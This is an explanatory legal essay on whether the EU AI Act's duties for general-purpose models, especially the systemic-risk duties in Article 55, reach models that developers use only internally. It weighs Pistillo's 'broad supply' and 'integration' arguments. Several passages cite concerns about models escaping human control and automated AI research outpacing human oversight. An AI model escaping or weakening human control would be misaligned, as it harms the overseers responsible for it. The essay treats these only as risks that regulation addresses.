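# Does the EU AI Act cover general-purpose AI models that are never released?

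## How the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices (such as social scoring), sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and imposes transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, and other firms build products on them. According to the European Commission's summary, the Act applies to anyone, inside or outside the EU, who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, or who puts an AI system into service or uses one in the EU.

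A product on sale in Europe clearly meets this condition. It is harder to tell whether Chapter V covers a model that its developer has trained and uses every day but has never offered to anyone else. The answer depends on a few definitions, which are easier to follow with an example.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Suppose a company trains a large language model, which is a very large set of numerical parameters that produce text when given text. To turn the model into a coding agent, the company's engineers add an interface where a programmer types a request, access to a code repository, permission to run commands, and a loop that feeds the results back to the model. Under the Act, the language model is a general-purpose AI model and the coding agent is an AI system. The company could also build other systems on the same model, such as a chatbot and a search tool.

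Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definitions in Article 3 from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026. An AI system is a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. This second definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

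A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For systems, but not for models, putting them into service is enough. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission gives the example of a CV-screening tool: the firm that develops it is the provider, and the bank that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer. In the coding example, the company that sells the agent is the provider of both the model and the agent, and a software house that buys the agent is a deployer. If the company's own engineers use the agent, the company could be both provider and deployer. The Act has no corresponding role for someone who uses a model that isn't part of a system, because only systems can have deployers.

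### Two tiers of duties

Chapter V places two tiers of duties on providers of general-purpose models. The lower tier, in Article 53, applies to every such model. The provider must draw up technical documentation, give the firms that build systems on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's table of the duties, also lists cooperating with the authorities and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model falls into the upper tier.

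These duties are mostly paperwork, and they make most sense for a model that other people will build on. A summary of training content is of little use to a copyright holder who does not know the model exists, and if a model has no downstream customers, there is nobody to receive the documentation meant for them.

The upper tier, in Article 55, is different in kind. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and adds four duties:

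- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. The text of Article 55(1)(b) in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* extends this to risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models.
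- It must monitor, address and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of these includes deaths, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- It must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

None of these depends on having customers. Thieves can steal the parameters of an unreleased model, and an unreleased model can malfunction while running on its developer's own machines. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. Whether the Act covers unreleased models therefore matters mainly because of Article 55.

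A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51(2), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above this threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it using criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can also adjust the threshold as technology changes.

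The presumption depends on how much computation was used to train the model, regardless of whether it has been released. An unreleased model could therefore have every technical feature of a model with systemic risk. Whether its developer owes any duties for it is a separate question, because Articles 53 and 55 bind "providers", and the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market.

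The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how providers can meet Article 55's requirements in practice, including those on evaluation and mitigation. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance (closing provisions of Article 55, in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

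### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces Article 113, which delayed one article on general-purpose models, Article 101 on fines, until the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the duties bound providers but the Commission could not fine them. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

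Article 111(3) gives providers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models into line if they were already on the market before 2 August 2025. This grace period depends on when a model was put on the market, not when it was trained. A developer that finished a model in the spring of 2025, kept it in-house and first sold access in 2026 would get no extra time. A model that never reaches the market has no starting date under this timetable.

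In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. Most of the attention went to its postponement of the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For unreleased models one needs to know whether it also touched the provisions on scope, definitions or general-purpose models. It barely did:

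| Part of the Act | What the Omnibus changed | Effect on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 (scope) | Paragraphs 2 and 7, and a new paragraph 13, on regulated products and data protection | None; paragraphs 1, 6 and 8 stand as before |
| Article 3 (definitions) | "Safety component", and two new definitions for smaller companies | None |
| Articles 51 to 55 (general-purpose models) | Nothing | None |
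| Articles 111(3) and 113(b) (dates for general-purpose models) | Nothing | None |

Legal analysis of these provisions from before July 2026 is therefore still analysis of the law in force.

Under the new Article 75(1)(a), added by amendment, the AI Office has exclusive supervision of a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that also supervises the models. There are exceptions for a few categories, such as systems related to regulated products. The AI Office's exclusive supervision also extends to the deployer when the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. A developer's in-house coding agent fits that description well. The amendment determines which authority supervises systems that the Act already covers, but it does not extend the Act to new systems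 or models.

### Internal deployment

AI companies and researchers use the term "internal deployment", which does not appear in the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of legal commentary, uses it for situations in which a provider develops a model or system and makes it available for use within the provider itself. This may be temporary, before a public release, or last for the model's whole life. The term covers a company lawyer who drafts a contract with the model as well as a fleet of agents that runs experiments with little supervision. Definitions differ slightly on outside access. Acharya and Delaney, whom Pistillo cites, still call a model internal when a few outside experts have access to it, whereas Meta's framework reserves the term for models available exclusively to Meta personnel.

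Developers use their models internally before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public in March 2023. More recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside a model, describe the same practice. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Anthropic also reported substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before deployment, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version.

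The companies' own admissions are good evidence that they use models internally before releasing them. They are weaker evidence of how far ahead the internal models are, because the six-month figure comes from one model several years ago and the quoted passages on the 2026 models give no durations. It may also be hard to say, for legal purposes, when development ends and use begins, since Anthropic's staff were using Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it.

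Researchers worry most about the use of AI models for AI research itself. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help develop later ones, and OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers fear that if models do much of the work of building later models, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control, inside a company, before any release. The Code of Practice lists the capability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk. As Pistillo points out, developers use internal models for this work, so it matters a good deal whether they have to evaluate those models too.

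California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The EU AI Act has no such explicit requirement, and Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

Once the Act covers a model, its provider may have duties that apply even before release, and the Code of Practice is written on that assumption. That does not settle whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

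### The difference in wording

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose AI models only when they place those models on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union, so there is at least a textual basis for applying the Act to a developer's own coding agent when the developer runs it in a European office. The article provides no such basis for the underlying model. This leaves open whether the duties for models with systemic risk still apply to a model that only its developer uses.

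Several provisions and official statements favour coverage:

- Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service so as to include supply "for own use in the Union".
- Article 2(1)(b) and (c) extend the Act to deployers of AI systems located in the Union, and to providers and deployers elsewhere when the system's output is used in the Union.
- Article 3(10) counts a commercial supply of a model as making it available on the market even if the supply is only for "use" in the Union and nobody pays.
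- Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises it, models with systemic risk do not qualify.
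- Article 55(1)(b) includes development and use among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess.
- The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 include a model used for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines ties this to processes that are essential for a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

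Others count against it:

- Article 2(1)(a) itself omits "putting into service" for models.
- Article 3(3) makes someone the provider of a model only if they place it on the market, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service for systems alone.
- Article 3(63) leaves models in research, development or prototyping before their placing on the market out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.
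- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer creates specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, relies on this provision and Article 3(63) for its view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

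## What "placing on the market" means

Article 3(9) of the Act defines "placing on the market" as the first "making available" of an AI system or general-purpose AI model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

These definitions are easy to apply to a model that a company sells. For a model that never leaves the company, the answer depends on whether "supply" requires a recipient outside the company. If it does, internal use alone does not meet the definition, but if a company can supply a model to its own staff, most internal use does. The text favours requiring an outside recipient. However, one example in the Commission's own guidance supports counting supply to staff, and Matteo Pistillo has developed an argument for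 that reading.

### Where the wording comes from

This vocabulary comes from EU product law, which covers toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a handbook on that law, defines making available in almost the same words as Article 3(10) and traces the definition to legislation of 2008 and 2019. Product law refers to supply for "distribution, consumption or use", but the Act leaves out "consumption".

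The Blue Guide is older than the Act, and its examples are physical goods. It still matters here because the Commission wants its own later examples for general-purpose models to be read in line with the Guide. The Guide is not legally binding, but the authorities that enforce product rules rely on it heavily, according to *The New Blue* (2022), a note on the revised edition by the law firm Cooley.

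**First making available.** For goods, the European Commission applies this test to each individual item, not to the type. Each toaster is placed on the market separately, even if the manufacturer has sold the same design for years. This approach fits AI models poorly, because a developer can serve all its customers from one set of parameters. The Act's definition refers to the model itself, so presumably the first supply to anyone is the one that counts. Whether a retrained version is a new model, with its own first supply, depends on how the Commission defines a model's lifecycle.

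According to the European Commission, making a product available requires an offer or agreement "between two or more legal or natural persons" to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. The agreement can be verbal, and it can be a sale, loan, hire, lease or gift. No physical handover is needed, but the manufacturer must have finished making the product, so a promise to build something later does not count.

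A customer who uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, gets the right to send requests and receive answers but never receives the model's parameters. Recital 97 nevertheless lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, so for models a right of access must be enough. This loosens the idea of a transfer but still involves two parties.

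The supply can be **for distribution or use**, so it counts whether a developer supplies a model to a reseller who never runs it or to a firm that runs it but doesn't pass it on. The Commission takes "use" to mean the manufacturer's intended purpose under reasonably foreseeable conditions, which is usually the end use.

The European Commission understands "**in the course of a commercial activity**" as providing goods in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can meet this test, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what kind of product it is and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count as commercial activity. A company whose business is training frontier models will find it hard to argue that it supplies them non-commercially.

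A product can be on the market whether it is supplied for payment or free of charge. A developer therefore can't argue that it hasn't marketed a model because it hasn't charged for it, but this doesn't settle whether the developer has supplied the model to anyone.

### Products made for one's own use

The European Commission also lists situations that do not count as placing on the market. One is when a product is "manufactured for one's own use", unless the relevant legislation covers own use, as the laws on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives do. Others are when a manufacturer keeps products in stock without yet supplying them, hands over pre-production units for testing, or shows products under controlled conditions at a trade fair or demonstration.

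The AI Act mentions own use only for AI systems, not models, so under the Blue Guide's default rule, a company that trains a model for its own use has not placed it on the market.

The same document contains an example that seems to contradict this. A manufacturer gives its employees some of the personal computers it makes to use. The Commission concludes that the manufacturer has supplied those computers for use on the Union market and has therefore placed them on the market. When the revised edition came out, Cooley noticed that this example appears to conflict with the long-standing exclusion for own use, which the Commission kept in the same edition.

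The two passages may be compatible. The computer maker takes machines from a production line that presumably exists to serve customers, whereas the exclusion concerns products that a company makes for itself. If that is the distinction, a developer that gives its staff early access to a model it plans to sell would resemble the computer maker. A developer that trains a model solely for its own engineers would fall outside the Act, which is odd because its project is the more secretive one.

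There are also reasons not to rely on the example at all. An employee who takes home a laptop possesses an object, whereas an engineer who sends requests to a model on the company's servers has received nothing comparable and is using the company's property to do the company's work. The Commission's example is only two sentences long, and the Commission introduces the whole list as hypothetical illustrations. The law firm Noerr criticises the Blue Guide more broadly. It argues that the Commission claims legislative powers it doesn't have when it stretches a definition beyond the wording of the legislation and calls the result guidance, as Noerr thinks it did with "placing on the market" in online trade.

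### The Commission's examples for general-purpose models

Recital 97 names four ways of placing a model on the market: through software libraries, through APIs, as a direct download and as a physical copy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat these and add others. A developer also places a model on the market when it first does one of the following in the Union:

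- offers the model through a cloud computing service;
- copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
- builds it into a chatbot that people reach through a website;
- builds it into a mobile app that it distributes through app stores.

In all eight examples, someone other than the developer receives the model or can use it, and even limited access is enough. A person who types a question into a chatbot has no contract for the model and may not know which model it is, but the developer has still placed that model on the market.

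The ninth and last example, on certain internal processes, involves no outside recipient. The Commission derives it from Recital 97.

The European Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and that each case must be assessed on its own facts. So a developer that disagrees with an example in the guidelines can expect the Commission to apply it anyway, and would have to persuade the court that the Commission is wrong.

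It is not entirely clear which text of the guidelines is current. The version that the Commission issued on 18 July 2025 is numbered C(2025) 5045 and is formally the annex to a communication approving *draft* guidelines. Pistillo, writing in May 2026, cites C(2025) 7719. The Commission's download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers them in all 24 official languages, next to an English-only communication approving the draft, without an explanation of the numbers. Most likely, the Commission approved the English text first and formally adopted all the language versions later under a new number, which would make C(2025) 7719 the one to cite.

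One law firm's note dates the guidelines to July 2026, but in May 2026 the Commission's page still gave the publication date as 18 July 2025. It seems more likely that the note has the year wrong than that it refers to a new edition. Pistillo quotes the example about internal processes from C(2025) 7719, and the same section of C(2025) 5045 also contains it, so the choice between the two documents makes little difference for unreleased models.

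### The broad reading of "supply"

Pistillo asks whether a developer could place a model on the market without letting anyone outside the company near it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, published an earlier version of his paper. He first works out the argument for AI systems and then applies it to models, which Articles 3(9) and 3(10) treat in the same words. It runs as follows:

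1. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available on the Union market.
2. It makes the model available by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.
3. The Act does not define "supply". Other EU product laws define making available *as* supply, so to supply a model is simply to make it available to someone.
4. The Act does not define "use" either, and the Commission interprets the word broadly elsewhere. Nothing in Article 3(10) limits it to use by outsiders.
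5. "In the course of a commercial activity" means in a business-related context, as in the Blue Guide. The EU's Deforestation Regulation, a 2023 law on commodities linked to forest loss, is more explicit, and its definition of the phrase refers to use "in the business of the operator or trader itself".
6. Payment is irrelevant, so it doesn't matter that staff pay nothing.
7. A developer that gives its European staff a model for their work has therefore supplied it for use in the course of a commercial activity, and has placed it on the market.

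If this is right, nearly all internal deployment in Europe falls under Chapter V. A company lawyer using an unreleased model to draft a contract would be enough to bring the model under it. Pistillo finds support in the guidelines' example of internal processes, which shows that the Commission does not think placing on the market always requires an outside customer.

The fifth step does not establish a supply, because a business can use a product commercially without anybody having supplied it. A bakery whose staff eat its bread at lunch may be using the bread "in its business", but it has not made a sale. The broad reading needs a supply, and the argument for one is in the third step, which is close to circular. Article 3(10) explains making available in terms of supply, and the third step then explains supply in terms of making available. The Blue Guide would avoid this circularity, but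 only by requiring two or more persons.

If employees counted as persons for this purpose, as the computer maker's employees evidently did for the Commission, the exclusion for own use would cover very little. Companies act through their employees, so almost any product that a company makes for its own use ends up in an employee's hands.

Pistillo himself doubts whether the broad reading respects the natural meaning of "placing on the market". People do not ordinarily say that a firm puts something on the market when it gives it to one of its own departments. He also points to a small difference in wording: putting into service covers a system supplied for own use "in the Union", while making available concerns use "on the Union market". The drafters had a phrase for use that merely happens inside the EU but chose a different one in Article 3(10).

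Pistillo's second, more damaging concession is that courts and regulators may not pursue the broad reading, because it would make one of the Act's terms nearly redundant. If placing on the market includes a company's own business use, it covers almost everything that putting into service covers. The only difference left would be that a provider can also put a system into service outside any business context. Yet the Act lists the two as alternatives in its scope provision and in its definition of a provider. Lawmakers sometimes repeat themselves, but a reading that creates this much overlap between two carefully defined terms is harder to defend.

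Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define "placing on the market" once, for systems and models together, so it is hard to see how the phrase could include own use for one and not the other. This counts against limiting the broad reading to models, where a defender might say the overlap does no harm because nobody can put a model into service under the Act. The broad reading would fill a gap for models, but that gap may be deliberate.

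The comparison with the Deforestation Regulation has a similar weakness. It shows that EU legislators say so explicitly when they want a company's own use to count as commercial activity. In the AI Act, they included "own use" in the definition of "putting into service" but not in the definition of "making available", and a court could reasonably infer that the omission was deliberate.

Even the Commission's example of internal processes only partly supports the broad reading. The example is limited to processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights, and this limit would be pointless if every business use by staff already counted. The Commission's position therefore falls between a strict two-party rule and the broad reading.

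The broad reading is possible, but a court would probably reject it if it were the only argument for coverage. Pistillo seems to agree, since he calls the argument based on a developer's own AI systems more persuasive.

### Three test cases

Suppose a developer has finished training a model above the threshold for systemic risk and has not announced a release. Suppose also that everyone who receives or uses it is in the EU, so geography is not an issue.

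A developer runs a free three-month beta that gives ten outside companies access to its model through an API. Each agreement has two parties and gives the company a right to use the model, and the developer acts in the course of its business. The lack of payment makes no difference, and Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of recipients. The developer has very probably placed the model on the market, even though it was never released to the public.

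The developer's best defence is that the beta is a test. The Blue Guide excludes pre-production units that a manufacturer transfers for testing or validation while they are still "in the stage of manufacture". This could cover a two-week trial in which the firms run set exercises on an unfinished model and report its failures. The defence is much weaker if the firms use a finished model on real work for their own customers. The label "beta" should not settle this, since software companies have left products in beta for years. Article 2(8) of the Act separately excludes testing before a model is placed on the market, but it does not cover what happens afterwards.

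The date of placing on the market could matter too, because models already on the market before August 2025 get a grace period and some duties run from that date. The European Commission counts even an offer as a form of supply, if the product already exists. But when EU customers order goods online from outside the EU, it treats the goods as placed on the market when the order is confirmed. By analogy, the developer would place its model on the market when it confirmed the first firm's access, not when it sent out invitations.

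A developer might keep its model from outsiders but copy it to a wholly owned subsidiary in the EU. A subsidiary is normally a separate legal person, so this transfer satisfies the two-party requirement, at least formally.

A developer that gives a model to its own subsidiary to sell access to it has fairly clearly placed the model on the market. In one of the European Commission's examples, a manufacturer sends a toy to its own distribution branch, and the toy is on the market from the day the manufacturer sends it. A developer could therefore have duties before the subsidiary has any customers.

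The case is harder if the subsidiary's engineers use the model only for the group's own research. The wording still fits, because one legal person supplies the model to another, for use, in a business context. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) contain no exception for corporate groups, although the 2026 amendments do refer to groups where they reorganise supervision. On the other hand, the toy example is about distribution, and a model shared only among companies with the same owner has not reached a market in any ordinary sense.

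The literal answer would also make the Act's application depend on the company's legal structure. A developer would have placed its model on the market if its European engineers worked for a subsidiary, but not if it employed them directly through a local office. A court might accept that result, since separate legal personality often has consequences in company law. It might equally look at the group as a whole and ask whether anyone outside it has received anything. A developer should be less confident of the answer here than in the other two cases.

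**A tool for employees only.** In the last case, the developer builds a coding agent on the model that only its own employees will ever use. On the ordinary reading there is no supply, and the Blue Guide's exclusion for own use supports this. On the broad reading the developer has placed the model on the market, and the computer maker's employees are the closest precedent. All the objections to the broad reading apply here, so Articles 3(9) and 3(10) on their own probably leave the model outside Chapter V.

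The rule differs for the coding agent because it is an AI system, and the AI Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, an employer that provides a product for its employees puts it into service when they first use it.

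## Putting a system into service for the developer's own use

Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying an AI system, for its intended purpose, "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". A company that builds a system for itself and gives it to its European staff meets the "own use" part of this definition, even without a customer or a public launch. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who puts a system into service in the Union, wherever they are based, so the Act covers many internal AI systems that their developers will never sell.

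The duties in Article 55 apply to the model, and an Act that covers a system does not necessarily cover the model inside it. The main argument for extending coverage from the system to the model relies on one sentence in Recital 97. Pistillo prefers this argument to the broad reading of "supply".

### What counts as own use

Under Article 3(11), a company can supply an AI system to itself, so a system can be put into service without an outside recipient. For models, the lack of an outside recipient probably rules out the broad reading. Pistillo points out that the definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between internal and external users either.

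The developer must also supply the system for its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) derives from the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. An internal tool has no sales materials and may have no instructions beyond a page on the company's intranet. Pistillo argues that if the provider meant to deploy the system internally, internal deployment is its intended purpose. That seems right, since a developer could otherwise escape the Act by writing no instructions.

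The condition still matters because it separates testing a system from relying on it. Engineers who run a coding agent on old bugs to see whether it works are testing it, but once they have it write the company's code, they are using it for its purpose. The change may be gradual, as it seems to have been with Claude Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic.

Google DeepMind built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on its Gemini models. According to the company, the agent made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. If a developer's staff use an agent like this for their work in an EU office, the developer has put it into service in the EU, even if nobody outside the company uses it.

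### The integration argument

Suppose a US developer trains a model above the threshold for systemic risk and doesn't release it. It builds the model into a coding agent for its engineers, some of whom work in Dublin. The argument for applying the model duties runs as follows:

1. The model, together with its interface, its tools and its access to the company's code, is an AI system under Article 3(1).
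2. By giving the agent to the Dublin engineers for their work, the developer puts that system into service for its own use in the Union.
3. Recital 97 deals with a provider that builds its own model into its own system and then makes the system available on the market or puts it into service. In that case, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The developer has therefore placed a general-purpose AI model on the market. This makes it the model's provider under Article 3(3) and brings it within Article 2(1)(a).
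5. The developer owes the duties in Article 53 and, because the model has systemic risk, those in Article 55 as well.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes the earlier version of Pistillo's paper, uses the same reasoning. It rejects the opposing view mainly because frontier developers generally build their models into systems before using them internally.

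This argument reads the definition of putting into service literally and uses Recital 97 to extend the conclusion from the system to the model, so it doesn't need a strained reading of "supply". Its weak points are where to draw the line between a model and a system, and whether a recital can treat a model as placed on the market when the articles do not.

### When a model becomes a system

Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become a system. The European Commission says in its FAQ that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually counts as a system because it has some form of interface. The Dublin coding agent easily counts as a system.

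Neither Recital 97 nor the Commission's answer settles whether a model becomes a system when an engineer logs into a server, loads the model and types requests at a bare command line. A command line is an interface, but "user interface" must mean more than a channel for input and output, because Recital 97 also lists APIs among the ways of placing a *model* on the market, and an API is an interface too. If every interface turned a model into a system, a customer with API access would always receive a system and never just a model. A command line probably does make the model a system when staff use it for their daily work, because it is then their user interface, but not when researchers use it only to inspect the model.

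A developer can also run a model without a user, for example by having a script prompt it to write training data or grade another model's answers. Article 3(1) requires inputs, outputs and some degree of autonomy, but not a human user. The script, storage and hardware are also components beyond the model, so the setup could count as a system. But that reading comes close to saying that any model becomes a system when someone runs it, which would leave little of the Act's distinction between models and systems.

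Pistillo accepts that the Act does not cover a model until its developer releases it or builds it into a system. He considers this gap small, because a model needs computing power, information and permission to act before it can do much for its developer. His argument is convincing for an agent that runs experiments, but less so for the overnight script, which needs few permissions and may contribute a good deal to the next model.

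### Whether a recital can create a placing on the market

Neither Article 2(1)(a) nor the definitions in Articles 3(9) and 3(10) contain a rule that treats an integrated model as placed on the market. A recital can help interpret an article but can't add a duty that the articles lack. A court would therefore have to decide whether Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or adds to it.

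A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model supplies the model to its customers as part of the chatbot. Article 3(10) would probably cover that even without the recital, so the recital mostly explains the article. With an in-house agent, nobody outside the company receives the model in any form. Article 3(10), on its ordinary reading, doesn't cover this case, but the recital treats it as placing the model on the market. A developer facing a fine would argue that only an article can extend the law in this way.

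The developer's lawyers could also point to the recital's wording that the model duties "should continue to apply" alongside those for systems, since duties can only continue if they already applied. On this reading, the sentence stops a company that has already released a model from shedding its duties by building the model into a product, but doesn't affect a model that never carried any duties. However, the word "therefore" in the recital makes the continuing duties a result of treating the model as placed on the market. That treatment would be unnecessary if the sentence covered only models already on the market, so "continue" looks more like loose drafting than a requirement that the model was released earlier.

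A better objection is that "put into service" would not be redundant here even if it excluded own use. A developer might build a system for a single bank and supply it directly to that bank as the deployer, and perhaps the drafters had only such cases in mind. But later in Recital 97, the drafters exempted some purely internal processes from the model duties, which they would have had no reason to do if a company's own use could never trigger those duties.

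According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2025 guidelines, like the recital, treat a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The Court of Justice might still find that the recital goes further than the article allows.

### Whether the omission was deliberate

The drafters seem to have left models out of "putting into service" on purpose. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a system or model and "places it on the market or puts the AI system into service". The shorter phrase "puts it into service" would have included models. Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(11) also apply "putting into service" only to systems.

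The drafters were less careful in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which both refer to AI *models* being put into service. That makes no sense if only systems can be put into service. Pistillo suggests, in what he calls speculation, that legislators may not have mentioned putting models into service in Article 2(1)(a) because Recital 97 already dealt with models inside systems. This is possible, though it would be strange to leave such a large part of the Act's scope to a recital.

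A deliberate omission would still be consistent with the integration argument. If the drafters assumed that people use models only as parts of systems, they would not have provided for putting a model into service on its own. They would have dealt with the model when it became part of a system, as Recital 97 does.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover internal systems based on weaker, narrower models but not those based on the strongest ones. He cites a May 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

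The Act can cover a system even when it doesn't cover the model, so the argument as stated goes too far. The Dublin coding agent is still an AI system that its developer has put into service, whatever model it runs on. But a simple program that ranks the company's job applicants will eventually have to meet the heavy requirements for high-risk systems, while an agent that can do AI research will face almost none, and nobody will have to evaluate its model. If companies release most of their internal models after the two-month lead, the model duties will soon apply anyway, so the gap is most serious for models that are never released.

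Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the Act regulates systems according to their use and deliberately regulates models more lightly. The lawyers Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, whom Pistillo cites, describe the model obligations as a "light" version of those for systems. That description fits the paperwork in Article 53 better than the duties in Article 55. The European Commission justifies the compute threshold by either a model's reach or its potential harm to, for example, public health, safety and security. An unreleased model has almost no reach, but it can still do harm. That is a good reason for legislators to want unreleased models covered, but it doesn't show that they wrote the Act to cover them.

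### Where the developer has to use the system

Under Article 2(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, an AI system has a sufficient territorial link to the Union if its provider puts it into service there (point a), its deployer is there (point b) or people there use its output (point c). A model has such a link only if its provider places it on the Union market. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that all the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market involve the Union market.

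An engineer who uses an in-house agent in Dublin is clearly using it "in the Union", but it is doubtful whether she is using anything "on the Union market". The integration argument avoids this difficulty because Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market once the developer puts the system into service in the Union. Pistillo regards the exact meaning of both quoted phrases as unsettled.

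If a US developer's engineers use its agent in the EU, their location should decide whether the agent has been put into service there, even if the servers are in the United States, because the Blue Guide ties putting into service to first use "within the Union by the end user". It hardly matters who employs the engineers. If they work directly for the US company, it has put the agent into service for its own use. If they work for an Irish subsidiary, the parent has supplied the agent directly to a deployer, which Article 3(11) also covers, and the subsidiary falls under Article 2(1)(b).

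Pistillo suggests that the individual engineers could be deployers too. This is less convincing, because a deployer uses a system under its own authority, and an employee normally uses the company's tools under the company's authority.

Using a system in a London or Zurich office doesn't put it into service in the Union, since neither city is in the EU. A Californian engineer who checks on an experiment from a Paris hotel probably doesn't either, because Article 3(11) requires the developer to supply the system *for* use in the Union, and an unplanned login hardly meets that requirement.

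Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that uses an internal system abroad to speed up its AI research and shares the results with its staff in the EU, who then use them. Outputs under the Act include content and recommendations, so a research report or code would count. Article 2(1)(c) could therefore reach very far, since code that an agent writes in California may end up in products that Europeans use. Recital 22 narrows this somewhat by referring to output "intended to be used in the Union".

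Using a system's output in the EU doesn't seem to trigger the duties for models. Article 2(1)(c) mentions only systems, and under Recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market only if the provider has made the system available or put it into service. A company that runs its agent in California and emails the results to Dublin has sent output to the Union, but it has not supplied the system for use there. If using the output already counted as using the system, Article 2(1)(c) would be largely unnecessary. Apollo Research counts the use of outputs in the EU as a trigger for the Act, which is therefore correct for the system but not for the model.

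If people run and use a model only in California and no output goes to the Union, none of the Act's territorial links applies, even if the model far exceeds the compute threshold and an accident with it could cause damage in Europe. This is also true if the developer sells other models in the EU, unless the Commission regards the unreleased model as a version of one of them.

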